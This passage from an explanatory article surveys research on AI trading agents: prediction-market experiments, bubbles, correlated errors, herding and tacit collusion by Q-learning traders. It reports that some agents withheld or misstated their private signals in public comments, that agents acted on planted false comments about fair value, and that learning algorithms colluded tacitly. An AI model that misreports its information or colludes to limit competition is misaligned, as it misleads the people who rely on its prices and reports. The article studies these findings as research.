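| Very hard | exactly two are Yes | the other two signals | Yes, Yes, Yes | 50p, 50p, 0 |

In the hard version, the first agent has a Yes signal. The other two signals are both Yes with probability one quarter, so it sets the price at 25p. It would have set the price at 0 if its signal had been No, so the others now know that the first signal is Yes. The second agent's signal is also Yes, so it raises the price to 50p because only the third signal is still in doubt. The third agent can work out the first two signals from the two prices. Its own signal is also Yes, so it raises the price to £1.

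The very hard version requires an agent to learn something from a price that doesn't move. All three signals are Yes, so the contract is worthless, but each agent sees only the other two agents' signals. The first agent sees two Yes signals. The contract pays if its own signal is No but not if it is Yes, so the agent sets the price at 50p. It would have set the same price after seeing one Yes and one No. It could have known that the contract was worthless only if it had seen two Nos. Its price therefore reveals only that the second and third signals are not both No.

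The second agent sees that the first and third signals are Yes and also leaves the price at 50p. If the third signal had been No, the second agent could have worked out from the first price that its own signal was Yes. It would then have known all three signals and moved the price to 0 or £1. Because it didn't move the price, the third agent can conclude that its own signal is Yes. The third agent already sees that the other two are Yes, so it should cut the price to 0, which would earn it about £69.

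This contract is separable even though two of the three ideal prices are 50p. In Ostrovsky's test, each trader casts a hypothetical vote based only on what it knows. Here, an agent votes −1 if it sees two Yes signals, +4 if it sees one of each and −10 if it sees two Nos. The votes add up to −3 with three Yes signals, 7 with two, −2 with one and −30 with none, so the total is positive only when the contract pays.

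The market can't get stuck with every agent's estimate equal to the price. If it did, no agent's information would help predict whether the contract was worth more or less than the price, so the votes wouldn't help either. But the total vote predicts this perfectly.

The very hard version is based on a well-known puzzle, in which three girls must each work out the colour of her own hat from the others' silence. When Galanis asked the models about the puzzle in a separate session, they described it fairly accurately. But he found no sign in the agents' messages during trading that any of them had recognised it.

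### Stronger models hedge where weaker ones were wrong

The first 1,772 markets, in January 2026, used eight models, from small ones that Galanis ran locally to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. He arranged them in twelve teams, of which eight each used copies of a single model and four mixed different models. In the easy and medium versions, the median market ended with the correct answer priced at almost £1. The median fell to 73p in the hard version and 50p in the very hard one, which is no better than chance. The 1,728 later markets, in which agents received feedback on the first ones, showed the same pattern.

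Some agents made mistakes before they had to interpret anyone else's trades. In one easy market, the first agent correctly put the chance of Yes at 75%, but then planned to buy about 534 shares, which would raise the price from 50p to 99.5p. It wrote that this price was "still below my true belief". If the chance was 75%, the trade would lose about £65 on average. The agent made this mistake even though the software told each agent how far different trades would move the price.

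In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table compares these markets with the first wave. A market counts as correct if its final price was within 10p of the true value, undecided if it was within 10p of 50p, and confidently wrong if it was within 10p of the wrong answer. The remaining markets ended between these ranges.

| Version | Correct, January | Correct, April | Undecided, January | Undecided, April | Confidently wrong, January | Confidently wrong, April |
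|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69% | 81% | 4% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Medium | 69% | 100% | 5% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Hard | 44% | 51% | 8% | 8% | 26% | 19% |
| Very hard | 19% | 17% | 38% | 66% | 30% | 10% |

The newer models clearly did better in the easy and medium versions. Their small gain in the hard version could be chance, since there were only 144 April markets of each kind. In the very hard version, they were no more likely to find the answer but much less likely to be confidently wrong. The first two agents are supposed to leave the price at 50p, so a market that ends at 50p may have gone well until the last step.

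This change would help a trader, who loses less at 50p than at the wrong extreme. It also avoids misleading people who read the price, although they still learn nothing about the answer from a price of 50p. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since April, so these results may understate what current agents can do.

The design makes it hard to judge how informative the prices were, because each version had only one true outcome. The contract always paid £1 in the hard version and never paid in the very hard one. The least capable teams' prices drifted towards 75p in both. That was fairly close to the contract's value in the first case and far from it in the second, but someone who saw only the price could not have told which contract was worth £1. Measuring how informative prices are would require running the same version many times with different signals.

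The agents also earned less than theory predicts. If each agent had set the price at its own correct estimate, the average profit would have been £25. The average agent in the first wave lost £46, and Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to make money. Agents earned more when their own model scored higher on a general capability index, and less when their team's average score was higher. More capable teams mostly avoided disastrous prices and had little effect on the median market.

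### How human traders compare

Human traders also leave much of their private information out of prices. Galanis cites a 2021 study by Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth, who examined 664 experimental markets from five earlier studies. Prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the traders' private information.

People also struggle with the reasoning that the very hard version requires. In Roberto Weber's 2001 experiment with a similar puzzle, nearly everyone behaved as theory predicts in the simplest case, but far fewer did as the number of steps increased. Terri Kneeland estimated in 2015 that 93% of her subjects acted rationally, but that only 44% also acted as though they expected others to reason about the rationality of others.

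Galanis concludes that AI agents can manage about two levels of reasoning about others, which is close to the human limit. This seems plausible, but none of his four versions included human traders. The 50% figure comes from different markets with different rules, so we can't use it to tell whether people would have done better or worse than his agents.

### Bubbles around a value that everyone knows

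An agent that can't infer what others know might still be able to price an asset when it has all the relevant facts. Ouyang and Sui tested this in an easy case. Each of their agents started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest per round, and a share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability. The average dividend is 0.7, so a share is worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14. After 20 rounds, the experimenters bought back every share for exactly 14. They told the agents all of this in the instructions, including that a share was worth 14.

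In each round, the agents submitted the prices at which they would buy or sell, and the software chose the price at which the most shares would change hands. Across all the markets, the average price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back. Buying a share at 20 makes little sense as an investment, because the expected dividend is only 3.5% of the price, less than the interest on cash, and anyone who still holds the share at the end loses 6.

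Results varied widely among the fourteen models. When all 20 agents in a market ran on the same model, the typical price error was below about 0.6 for six models and above 4 for another six. Prices were almost exactly right with DeepSeek V3, but the error was over 10 with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of the same Llama model, had an error of only about 0.2. Bubbles were therefore common, but not every model produced them.

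Ouyang and Sui trace the bubbles to a feedback loop. Agents expected price rises to continue, so after a rise they placed more buy orders than sell orders, and this imbalance predicted a higher price in the next round. The agents' written plans suggest that many knew the shares were overpriced. When the price was above 14, the plans more often mentioned following the trend and reselling at a higher price. A language model scored the plans, and stated reasons are not always the real ones, but the scores were consistent with the agents' trades.

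If agents bought because they expected to resell, ignorance of fundamental value did not cause the bubble. Each agent had to guess what others would pay next, even if it knew that a share was worth 14.

### When forecasts set the price

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, took this problem further. Their agents never traded. Six of them forecast the price of an asset over 50 rounds, and their forecasts determined the price:

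price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The asset pays an average dividend of 3 and the interest rate is 5%, so its fundamental value is 3 / 0.05 = 60. Agents knew the dividend and the interest rate but had to work out the value themselves. They didn't know the formula for the price.

The price is 60 if all six agents forecast 60, and about 193 if they all forecast 200. Agents earned more the closer their forecasts were to the price, and nothing if they were off by 7 or more. An agent that knew the true value was 60 and kept forecasting it would have earned nothing once the price reached 67.

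Five of the fifteen models produced bubbles, which Saxena and colleagues define as a price above 300 for at least three rounds in a row. Four of the five did so in every run. With OLMO-Think, prices typically peaked at about 950, close to the maximum the rules allowed. Seven models produced no bubbles, but at least 79% of their agents made systematically biased forecasts. The remaining three, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or very near 60.

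Cars Hommes and colleagues published the original version of this experiment in 2008. It used human forecasters, and five of the six groups produced bubbles. Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results, although its bubbles grew faster and took longer to collapse.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability, because weak models don't extrapolate trends aggressively enough to start one and strong models calculate the asset's value and stick to it. In support of this, Qwen3-14B produced bubbles with step-by-step reasoning switched on and none with it off. However, o3 does not fit this pattern perfectly, since it is fairly capable but produced a bubble in every run.

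Stronger models were also less reliable when they traded alongside different models. One market combined six models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own. Bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs with identical settings. The asset was worth 60 in every run. In some runs the price stayed near 60, but in others it was stable for 25 rounds and then soared, so the price in such a market could be a very poor guide to value.

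The strong models adapted to the agents around them. When Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, it began by forecasting 60, then switched to trying to predict the others' forecasts. It earned an average of 536 per round, against 388 for the Qwen agents, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously. It earned only 320 and slowed the bubbles.

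Gemini 3 Flash had some help from its training. It recognised the experiment from the instructions and sometimes cited the price formula, which it had not been given. Recognition alone does not explain good pricing, however, because o3 and GPT-4.1 also recognised the experiment, yet o3 produced bubbles and GPT-4.1 made mostly biased forecasts.

### Why the experiments disagree

According to Galanis, an earlier study by Thomas Henning and colleagues found in 2025 that language models priced an asset close to its fundamental value in a classic laboratory market where human traders consistently produce bubbles. Ouyang and Sui based their own market partly on that study, so the general type of market can't explain why their results differed.

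The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. In Ouyang and Sui's market, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 agents appeared rational but GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 agents did not, so testing only one of these pairs would have led to the opposite conclusion about AI agents from testing only the other. Mixing models also matters, as the six-model market shows. In Ouyang and Sui's experiment, adding DeepSeek V3 agents to a market of GPT-4o mini agents reduced the mispricing, but some other combinations did about as badly as the worse of the two models alone.

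The experimenters also define a bubble differently. Ouyang and Sui count any price above 14, while Saxena and colleagues require five times fundamental value, which would be 70 in Ouyang and Sui's market. GPT-4o mini was among the models most prone to bubbles in Ouyang and Sui's study. Saxena and colleagues classify it as free of bubbles, although it overpriced the asset by 26% on average in their study.

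Rewards are another likely cause. Saxena and colleagues paid agents only for predicting the price. Ouyang and Sui's agents could profit by trading on the true value, but they also received 5 units of cash for each forecast that came within 2.5 of the later price. With four forecasts in most rounds, these bonuses could total 315 units by the end, about twice the 156 units that an agent's starting cash and shares were worth. This gave agents a strong reason to think about where the price was heading, and each agent wrote its forecasts just before its orders. Nobody has run the market without the bonus to measure its effect.

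### Changing the bubbles with instructions

Ouyang and Sui also gave every agent in a market an extra instruction that encouraged or discouraged one of twenty habits. The table shows the results for five of them as average market prices, although the study's text describes the figures as scores for the habits themselves. The baseline is exactly the same for all twenty habits, which makes sense only if the figures are average market prices.

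| Habit | Price when encouraged | Price with no extra instruction | Price when discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.0 | 17.0 | 15.4 |
| Following price trends instead of news | 22.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |
| Believing that "this time is different" | 22.5 | 17.0 | 14.9 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.2 | 17.0 | 14.7 |
| Fearing losses more than valuing gains | 14.1 | 17.0 | 16.8 |

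Discouraging agents from extrapolating removed about three quarters of the overpricing. Encouraging them to fear losses removed nearly all of it, even though economists usually consider loss aversion a bias. Many of the other instructions had no clear effect. Saxena and colleagues likewise found that encouraging agents to extrapolate more aggressively made bubbles more likely.

Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators could require instructions of this kind in commercial trading agents. That would be harder than in the laboratory, where every agent received the same instruction. Some instructions also told agents to focus on the share's constant fundamental value, which the experimenters had already calculated for them. On a stock exchange, an agent given the same advice would have to estimate that value itself and could be wrong.

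### What the agents knew about one another

None of Galanis's agents could read the others' private reasoning, yet all 144 April markets in the medium version reached the right price. Agents can therefore pool private information without access to one another's reasons. But these agents had the advantage of knowing exactly who had which kind of information and how it determined the contract's value. A trader on a stock exchange usually doesn't know whether anyone has relevant information.

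The agents' task was also easier because there were no noise traders. In the very hard version, an unchanged price is a clue only because the second agent would have moved it if the third signal had been No. On an exchange, a price may stay unchanged because nobody has news or because a noise trader's sale offset an informed purchase. But real markets have many more traders, and a single specialist who sees the answer may be enough to correct the price.

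Opacity may have played a direct part in the very hard version. The third agent can draw the right conclusion only if it trusts the second agent to have reasoned correctly. Suppose it thinks that the second agent does so with probability k, and otherwise leaves the price at 50p whatever it sees. After an unchanged price, the chance that the contract pays is then:

(1 − k) / (2 − k)

The third agent should set the price at about 9p if k is 0.9, 33p if k is 0.5 and 44p if k is 0.2. Galanis counts final prices between 40p and 60p as undecided, so an agent that gave the second agent less than a one-in-three chance of reasoning correctly would be right to set a price in that range. He attributes these prices to the difficulty of reasoning about others, which may well be the main cause. But we can't tell from the final prices alone whether an agent lost track of the argument or doubted that its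 rival had followed it. If the third agent doubted the second, a truthful account of the second agent's reasoning would have been worth up to £69 to the third.

Galanis let agents comment publicly in half of the settings, and the comments made no measurable difference to how well prices matched the truth. His tests could have detected a fairly small change in the average error. If the agents had all reported their signals honestly, every market could have been solved at once. But their public comments averaged 40 words, against 84 for their private notes, and the agents were more likely to withhold or misstate their signals in the harder versions, where honest reports would have helped most.

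The agents had little to gain from this secrecy after their last trade, yet the first two agents in each market became no more open then. Markets could last 3, 6 or 9 rounds, and agents revealed more in those rounds even when the market continued, so they may have been reacting to the round numbers instead of planning ahead. The comments therefore show only that letting agents explain their trades doesn't make prices more accurate. To test whether true explanations would, an experimenter could publish each agent's actual signal in some markets and its reasoning in others, then compare the final prices.

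## Shared errors among AI traders

The case for trusting prices set by opaque traders depends on most of their errors being independent, so that they cancel out. A **correlated error** is one that many traders make together, so it stays in the price. The assumption of independence is doubtful for AI agents because thousands of them may run on the same few models and read the same news.

### How many independent traders a crowd is worth

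Suppose N traders each estimate what a share is worth, and the price is the average of their estimates. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two traders' errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

The variance of the total error is the sum of N variances, one for each trader, and N(N − 1) covariances, one for each trader paired with each other trader. Every covariance equals ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

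[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

Adding traders shrinks the first term in the brackets towards zero but does not change the second. If a typical error is $10 (so σ² is 100) and ρ is 0.5, the average of 100 traders' estimates has an error variance of 50.5, while the average of two independent estimates has an error variance of 50. At this correlation, the average is therefore never more accurate than that of two independent traders, however many traders there are. The table gives the equivalent number of independent traders for other correlations.

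| Correlation between errors | 10 traders are worth | 100 traders are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

A price can become less accurate even as individual traders become more accurate. Suppose ten people with independent errors of about $10 set a price, and AI agents gradually replace them. The agents' errors are typically only $5, but they have a correlation of 0.5 with one another.

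| AI agents among the ten traders | Variance of the error in the price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 13.8 |

The first few agents improve the price because they are more accurate than the people they replace. By the seventh, their shared error has cancelled the gain. Ten agents produce a worse price than ten people, although each agent is twice as accurate. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* develops a model with a similar rise and fall in price accuracy, in which language models add both information and correlated errors to the order flow. Whether real markets are near the point where more agents make prices worse depends on how strongly the agents' errors are correlated.

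### Seven models and 64 scenarios

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) estimated the correlation by splitting each trade into the part that responds to the gap between price and fundamental value, and the remainder. For example, a model that usually buys one share per dollar of mispricing should buy 20 shares when an asset worth $120 trades at $100. If it buys 26, the remainder is 6.

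One study gave seven language models 64 scenarios that varied in mispricing, price trends, volatility and analysts' views, and averaged each model's five answers per scenario. It then correlated the residuals for each of the 21 pairs of models. The correlation was higher for pairs that scored higher on general capability tests unrelated to trading. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

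The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models could not reduce it below 0.010. That implies an average correlation of about 0.48 between models, so averaging over an unlimited number of them would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging over two independent ones.

The finding about companies is weak. The study lists two models from each of four companies, so a set of seven contains only three pairs from the same company, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The link with capability is stronger, but it also comes from only seven models, each of which appears in six of the pairs. Two studies from outside finance, both cited by Ross and colleagues, give it some support. Kim and others studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Goel and others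 found that this agreement rose with capability.

Two models' remainders can also be correlated without a shared error, because an analyst's view or a price trend may contain useful information that both models weigh sensibly. Weaker models also answer more erratically, which hides any bias they share with others. Some of the rise in correlation with capability could therefore reflect steadier answers rather than more shared mistakes.

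### When the shared information is right, and when it is wrong

Correlated behaviour did no obvious harm in the next market that Ross and colleagues simulated. The fair value of its single asset started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through 100 rounds, and fell to $90 after two thirds. Each agent saw recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a slightly noisy signal of the fair value. The price followed fair value more closely as the experimenters replaced more noise traders with language models. In markets with only LLM agents, the average gap between price and fair value was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which responded more cautiously to each dollar of mispricing.

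Noise traders are an easy benchmark, since anyone who uses an accurate signal will do better than someone who trades at random. The result still shows that agents can behave alike and improve a price. If they all correctly value a share at $120, sharing the same reasoning doesn't make the price less accurate.

The experimenters then added eight comments to every agent's instructions in every round. All eight claimed that the fair-value signal was 25 to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. An agent that believed this would value a $120 share at $92 to $96, so at a price of $100 it would sell when it should buy. In markets with only LLM agents, the average gap between price and value rose to between five and seven times its level with noise traders alone. Generic comments that pointed in different directions did not cause a comparable increase.

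Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three models are too few to show that capability caused the difference.

This experiment is better evidence of what a shared mistake can do than of how often agents make one, because the researchers planted the error and instructed every agent to act on it. They ran each condition only three times, or five in the market without comments, and every market had one asset and one family of models. They also never gave different false comments to different agents, which would have shown how much of the damage came from the agents sharing the same error. On an exchange, agents have to estimate fair value for themselves. If they all got it wrong, a better-informed fund could profit by trading against them, but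 nobody in the simulation could do that.

Using a wider range of models would remove only part of the shared error. Suppose 30% of the variance in agents' errors comes from their model family, 20% from circumstances they all share and 50% from each agent alone. Copies of one model, however many there were, would then provide no more information than two independent traders, and agents spread across many families no more than five. In the simulation, the main shared circumstance was that agents started with identical portfolios, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time.

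### Agents that ignored the crowd

Traders can also make the same mistake by imitating one another. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, tested this by repeating an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Herding here means ignoring your own signal to follow the majority.

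Across four language models, the agents acted on their own signals in an average of 61% of decisions in one version of the market and 97% in another, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The professionals sometimes herded, but the agents never did. When the agents disregarded their signals, they traded against the majority.

The agents acted independently partly because they failed to learn from others. In the version where they almost always followed their signals, the market maker is unsure that there is any news, so herding can be profitable, as in Avery and Zemsky's model. In an example from Hansen and Lee (2026), four purchases and one sale had raised the price to 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, ignoring the earlier trades. Given those trades, the asset was worth 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so buying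 was right either way.

When the researchers added guidance on maximising profit, agents herded in 47% of decisions and their average expected profit rose from 3.80 to 14.95. Trading firms would have good reason to add similar guidance, so the original result may not describe the agents they would use. The four models are also old, and newer ones may need less guidance.

Another variation shows how agents can share an error without imitating anyone. When green signals meant good news and red ones bad news, agents acted correctly on them in 98.5% of decisions. When the researchers swapped the colours and explained the new meaning, that figure fell to 50.8%, and in 25% of decisions agents bought on bad news or sold on good news. They had presumably learned the usual meanings of red and green from their training text.

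### Agents that copied analysts

Language models seem to follow other people's opinions when they read them directly. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave models 8,868 analyst reports on companies and asked for a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst's rating 87.4% of the time when the researchers removed the sentence stating it, and 94.6% when they left it in. Agreement had little room to rise because the rest of the report usually supported the rating, but disagreement fell by more than half. The models also tended to follow fake ratings that contradicted the report.

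The analysts rated 72% of the companies bullish and only 0.3% bearish, so a model that copies their ratings will be just as optimistic. When the models were given the ratings, they and the analysts both predicted later share performance correctly about 33% of the time. A model that always answered "neutral" would have scored 40%, because the researchers classed 40% of the outcomes as neutral. Without the ratings, some models did better than the analysts and others did worse.

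*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) found a similar effect on forecasts of company earnings. When models saw the analysts' consensus, the share of their forecasts within the range of analysts' forecasts rose from 41.1% to 59.5%, but their forecasts became less accurate.

These results are compatible with the Federal Reserve experiments because the agents received other people's views in different forms. An analyst's rating gives agents an explicit conclusion, but to learn from a list of earlier trades they have to infer what each trader knew, and they often fail at such inferences, as in Galanis's markets. Agents may therefore be poor at imitating trades but quick to adopt written opinions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in Ouyang and Sui's bubbles did follow price trends.

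The Federal Reserve experiments also gave each agent its own signal, with errors that were independent by design, so they did not test what happens when many agents read the same analyst's report. Ren and colleagues note that nobody has tested which kind of behaviour is more common in live markets. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that it is also unknown whether agents follow the crowd more when markets are under stress.

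### Evidence from real share prices

In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks between February and November 2026. In more than 95% of the cases where each model recommended either buying or selling, all three recommended buying. The correlation between one model being right and another being right was 0.96, so the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers. Their majority view was right 59.9% of the time, whereas that of three equally accurate but independent models would have been right 64.9% of the time.

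The correlation is so high largely because the models nearly always recommended buying. Three advisers who always recommend buying will all be right when a share rises and all be wrong when it falls, whatever their reasoning. Zhang also excluded recommendations to hold, which left only 189 occasions when all three models recommended buying or selling, compared with 1,109 for Claude alone, so the sample probably misses many disagreements. The stocks were also mostly technology companies that Zhang had chosen. The data show that the models shared a bias toward buying, but not whether they misread the same facts about particular companies.

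Models disagreed much more on a different task. In *When Machines Disagree* (Cheng, Hu and Li, 2026), six leading models read news headlines and predicted share returns. Their predictions varied substantially between providers, which the paper attributes to systematic differences in how the models reason about causes. There may be no single correlation for AI traders, since models can share a general preference for shares and still interpret a headline differently.

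Researchers can use ChatGPT outages to study how a shared tool affects a real market. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, found that small investors' opinions about a given share diverged more during outages, and that a measure of how closely their opinions moved together across the market fell from 0.170 to 0.114. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* concluded that prices took longer to absorb information during outages. These findings suggest that the tool informs its users and makes them more alike, as the model with the hump assumes. But people made these trades, and agents that act without them could behave differently.

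### Agreement that looks like confirmation

In the drug company example, one trader in five is informed. Five purchases in a row justify a price of $18.84 if five traders decided separately, but only $16 if the orders came from copies of one agent that made a single decision.

Suppose the market maker can't tell which has happened, but initially puts the chance of copies at 10%. Five separate traders would all buy only about 4.4% of the time, while copies would all buy half the time. Five purchases in a row therefore raise the probability of copies to 56%, and the right price is about $17.25. After ten purchases in a row, the probability of copies is 95% and the right price falls to $16.20. Someone who treated the ten orders as separate decisions would price the asset at $19.83.

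Opacity itself causes harm when AI traders rely on the same evidence. If every agent cited the same press release, the market maker would know it had only one piece of evidence. Without their reasons, it may mistake repetition for independent confirmation. Even a cautious market maker loses information, because it has to discount traders who reached the same conclusion independently.

Disclosing the agents' reasons would not always reveal a shared error. Copies of an over-optimistic model might justify buying a company's shares with different true facts about the company, which would make them look more independent than they are.

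### Testing for shared errors without reading the reasons

Researchers can measure how alike agents are using only their orders. They can give many agents the same laboratory scenarios with known values, subtract the correct response from each order, and correlate the resulting errors across agents. Ross and colleagues argue that regulators need such audits of whole populations of models as well as tests of individual ones. The audits need many scenarios, because with 64, an estimated correlation of 0.5 between two models has a margin of error of almost 0.2.

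A regulator could also test live trading without collecting every order. Suppose the daily net purchases of each of 100 agents have a variance of 1. Their combined net purchases will have a variance of 100 if the agents trade independently, but 5,050 if the correlation between each pair is 0.5. Brokers would have to report only each agent's variance and their combined net purchases each day. Ren and colleagues point to existing measures of herding among investment funds that could serve the same purpose, but found no study that applied them to live trading by agents.

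A regulator can't distinguish shared errors from shared knowledge using live orders alone. If 100 agents buy an underpriced share, their orders are highly correlated, and the price moves closer to the share's value. To measure whether the agents were wrong together, the regulator would have to wait until that value became clear, as Zhang waited for later prices.

Laboratory tests can detect shared errors without waiting for an asset's true value to emerge, because the researcher sets that value. Agents that seem independent when responding to ordinary news may still make the same errors in response to unusual events, so the tests would have to include false reports and sudden shocks. The tests would miss differences between agents that come from their owners' private data and instructions.

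A reliable estimate of the correlation between agents' errors would help people interpret prices even if the agents remained opaque. If the correlation were 0.5, for example, they could treat the agreement of 100 agents like the agreement of about two independent ones.

### What central banks are doing

The Bank of England is mainly concerned that agents could destabilise markets. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden warned that agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in times of stress, especially if their goals drift from what their owners intended. She suggested building public policy aims into agents' objectives, or limiting or halting trading across the market if faulty models cause a meltdown. A halt could prevent forced sales at misleading prices, but prices would also stop reflecting news until trading resumed.

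The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and their interactions. It also said that AI was deepening connections across the financial system through shared technologies and providers. These are reasons to expect correlated errors, but not measurements of them.

The simulations that Breeden mentioned are part of Project Logos, which the Bank of England runs with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), LLM agents will manage portfolios in a simulated market and be compared with managers that follow fixed rules. The goal is to find out what makes their decisions more or less correlated. According to a poster for the project, the researchers will also examine behaviour under stress and test ways to change it, which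 could begin to fill the gap left by the herding experiments. However, the planned comparison does not include human managers, so it may not show whether replacing people with agents would make errors more correlated. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and does not appear to have published results since.

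## Collusion and manipulation by learning algorithms

AI traders can make a price less informative even when they make no mistakes. If two of them discover that a share is underpriced and each buys less than it would if they were competing, the price moves less and both pay less for their shares. This is **tacit collusion**, in which traders keep limiting their competition without any agreement or communication. The case for trusting opaque traders assumes that informed traders compete, so it depends on whether learning algorithms compete with each other.

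### Two rivals and a cartel

In the earlier example of Kyle's model, an asset's value averages $100 with a standard deviation of $10, and noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Suppose two insiders know the value, v. They buy x₁ and x₂ shares, and each share raises the price by λ dollars. One insider's expected profit is:

(v − 100 − λ(x₁ + x₂)) × x₁

His best order is (v − 100 − λx₂) / (2λ). The other insider faces the same problem, so each buys (v − 100) / (3λ) shares, and together they buy two thirds of (v − 100) / λ. A cartel would maximise joint profit by buying only half of (v − 100) / λ, as a single insider would. The table shows the results once market makers have adjusted λ to each case.

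| | Two rivals | Cartel of two |
|---|---|---|
| Shares each buys per dollar of mispricing | 71 | 50 |
| Average price if the asset is worth $110 | $106.67 | $105.00 |
| Uncertainty removed by the price | 67% | 50% |
| Expected profit of each | $2,357 | $2,500 |

When the traders compete, their combined orders have twice the variance of the noise, so the price removes two thirds of the uncertainty. Collusion reduces the variance of their orders to that of the noise, so the price removes only half. The price becomes a quarter less informative, although each trader earns only 6% more than it would by competing.

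Until market makers adjust, either member could earn more by cheating. If one buys 75 shares per dollar of mispricing while the other sticks to 50, the cheat's expected profit rises to about $2,813 and the partner's falls to $1,875. Economists have generally thought that people need to communicate to stop one another from cheating.

### How a Q-learning agent learns to trade

Dou and colleagues tested whether algorithms need to communicate to collude. Their traders used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a situation, called a state, and each column is an action. Each entry is the agent's estimate of the current and future profit from taking that action in that state.

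In every period, the agent does four things:

1. It finds the row for the current state.
2. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random.
3. It trades and observes its profit.
4. It revises the entry for the action it took and leaves the rest of the table alone.

The revision follows a fixed rule:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next state)

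The forgetting rate, α, is the weight on the latest experience, and ρ is the weight on future profits. In the main experiment, α was 0.01 and ρ was 0.95. Suppose an entry stands at 1,000, the agent earns 60, and the best entry in the row for the next state is 1,020. The latest experience is worth 60 + 0.95 × 1,020 = 1,029, so the entry rises to 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,029 = 1,000.29.

Each state consisted of the last period's price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 possible prices, ten possible values and 15 order sizes, each agent's table had 46,500 entries. The agents chose almost entirely at random at first, and the share of random choices then shrank towards zero. By then, an agent had tried each order size at random about 1.3 million times.

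The agent stores no description of a rival, and the other agent's behaviour affects what it learns only through prices and its own profits.

### Profits and prices in the experiment

Dou and colleagues put two of these agents into an extended version of Kyle's market. A new asset traded in each period, and the agents knew its value exactly. Besides noise traders, the market had investors who ignored news and bought more when the price was low, as some pension funds and chart-following small investors do. The market maker tried to limit its pricing errors and its inventory. It used data from the previous 10,000 periods to estimate how orders related to value.

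The researchers ran each version of the market 1,000 times, ending each run once neither agent's strategy had changed for a million periods. They placed the agents' profits on a scale from 0, for rivals who each maximise immediate profit, to 1, for a perfect cartel. With little noise and many investors who ignored news, the agents averaged about 0.75, which meant profits about 10% above the competitive level.

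Dou and colleagues report that greater collusion was accompanied by lower liquidity, less informative prices and larger pricing errors. They show the sizes of these effects only in charts, but their formulas imply the figures below for the low-noise market. The middle column assumes that the agents' orders were proportional to the mispricing. Informativeness is the variance of informed orders relative to that of noise orders, and liquidity is higher when an extra noise order changes the market maker's inventory less.

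| | Rivals | AI agents | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise for an asset worth $1.20 more than average | 80 cents | 70 cents | 60 cents |
| Informativeness (rivals = 100) | 100 | 77 | 56 |
| Liquidity (rivals = 100) | 100 | 70 | 50 |

The seemingly large drop in informativeness would hardly affect a reader who knew how prices related to value. This market had so little noise that she could multiply the price rise by the right number and recover the value almost exactly, whether or not the agents colluded. Collusion misleads her here by changing that number. If she wrongly assumed competition, she would turn a 70-cent rise into an estimate of $1.05 instead of $1.20.

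Collusion makes the price less informative, and the loss is larger when there is more noise. In the paper's high-noise market, noise traders' orders were about a third as variable as those of two rivals. By the same formulas, the price would remove about 91% of the uncertainty with rivals and 85% with a cartel. Kyle's original market has even more noise, and the figures there are the 67% and 50% calculated above.

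### Punishment when noise is low

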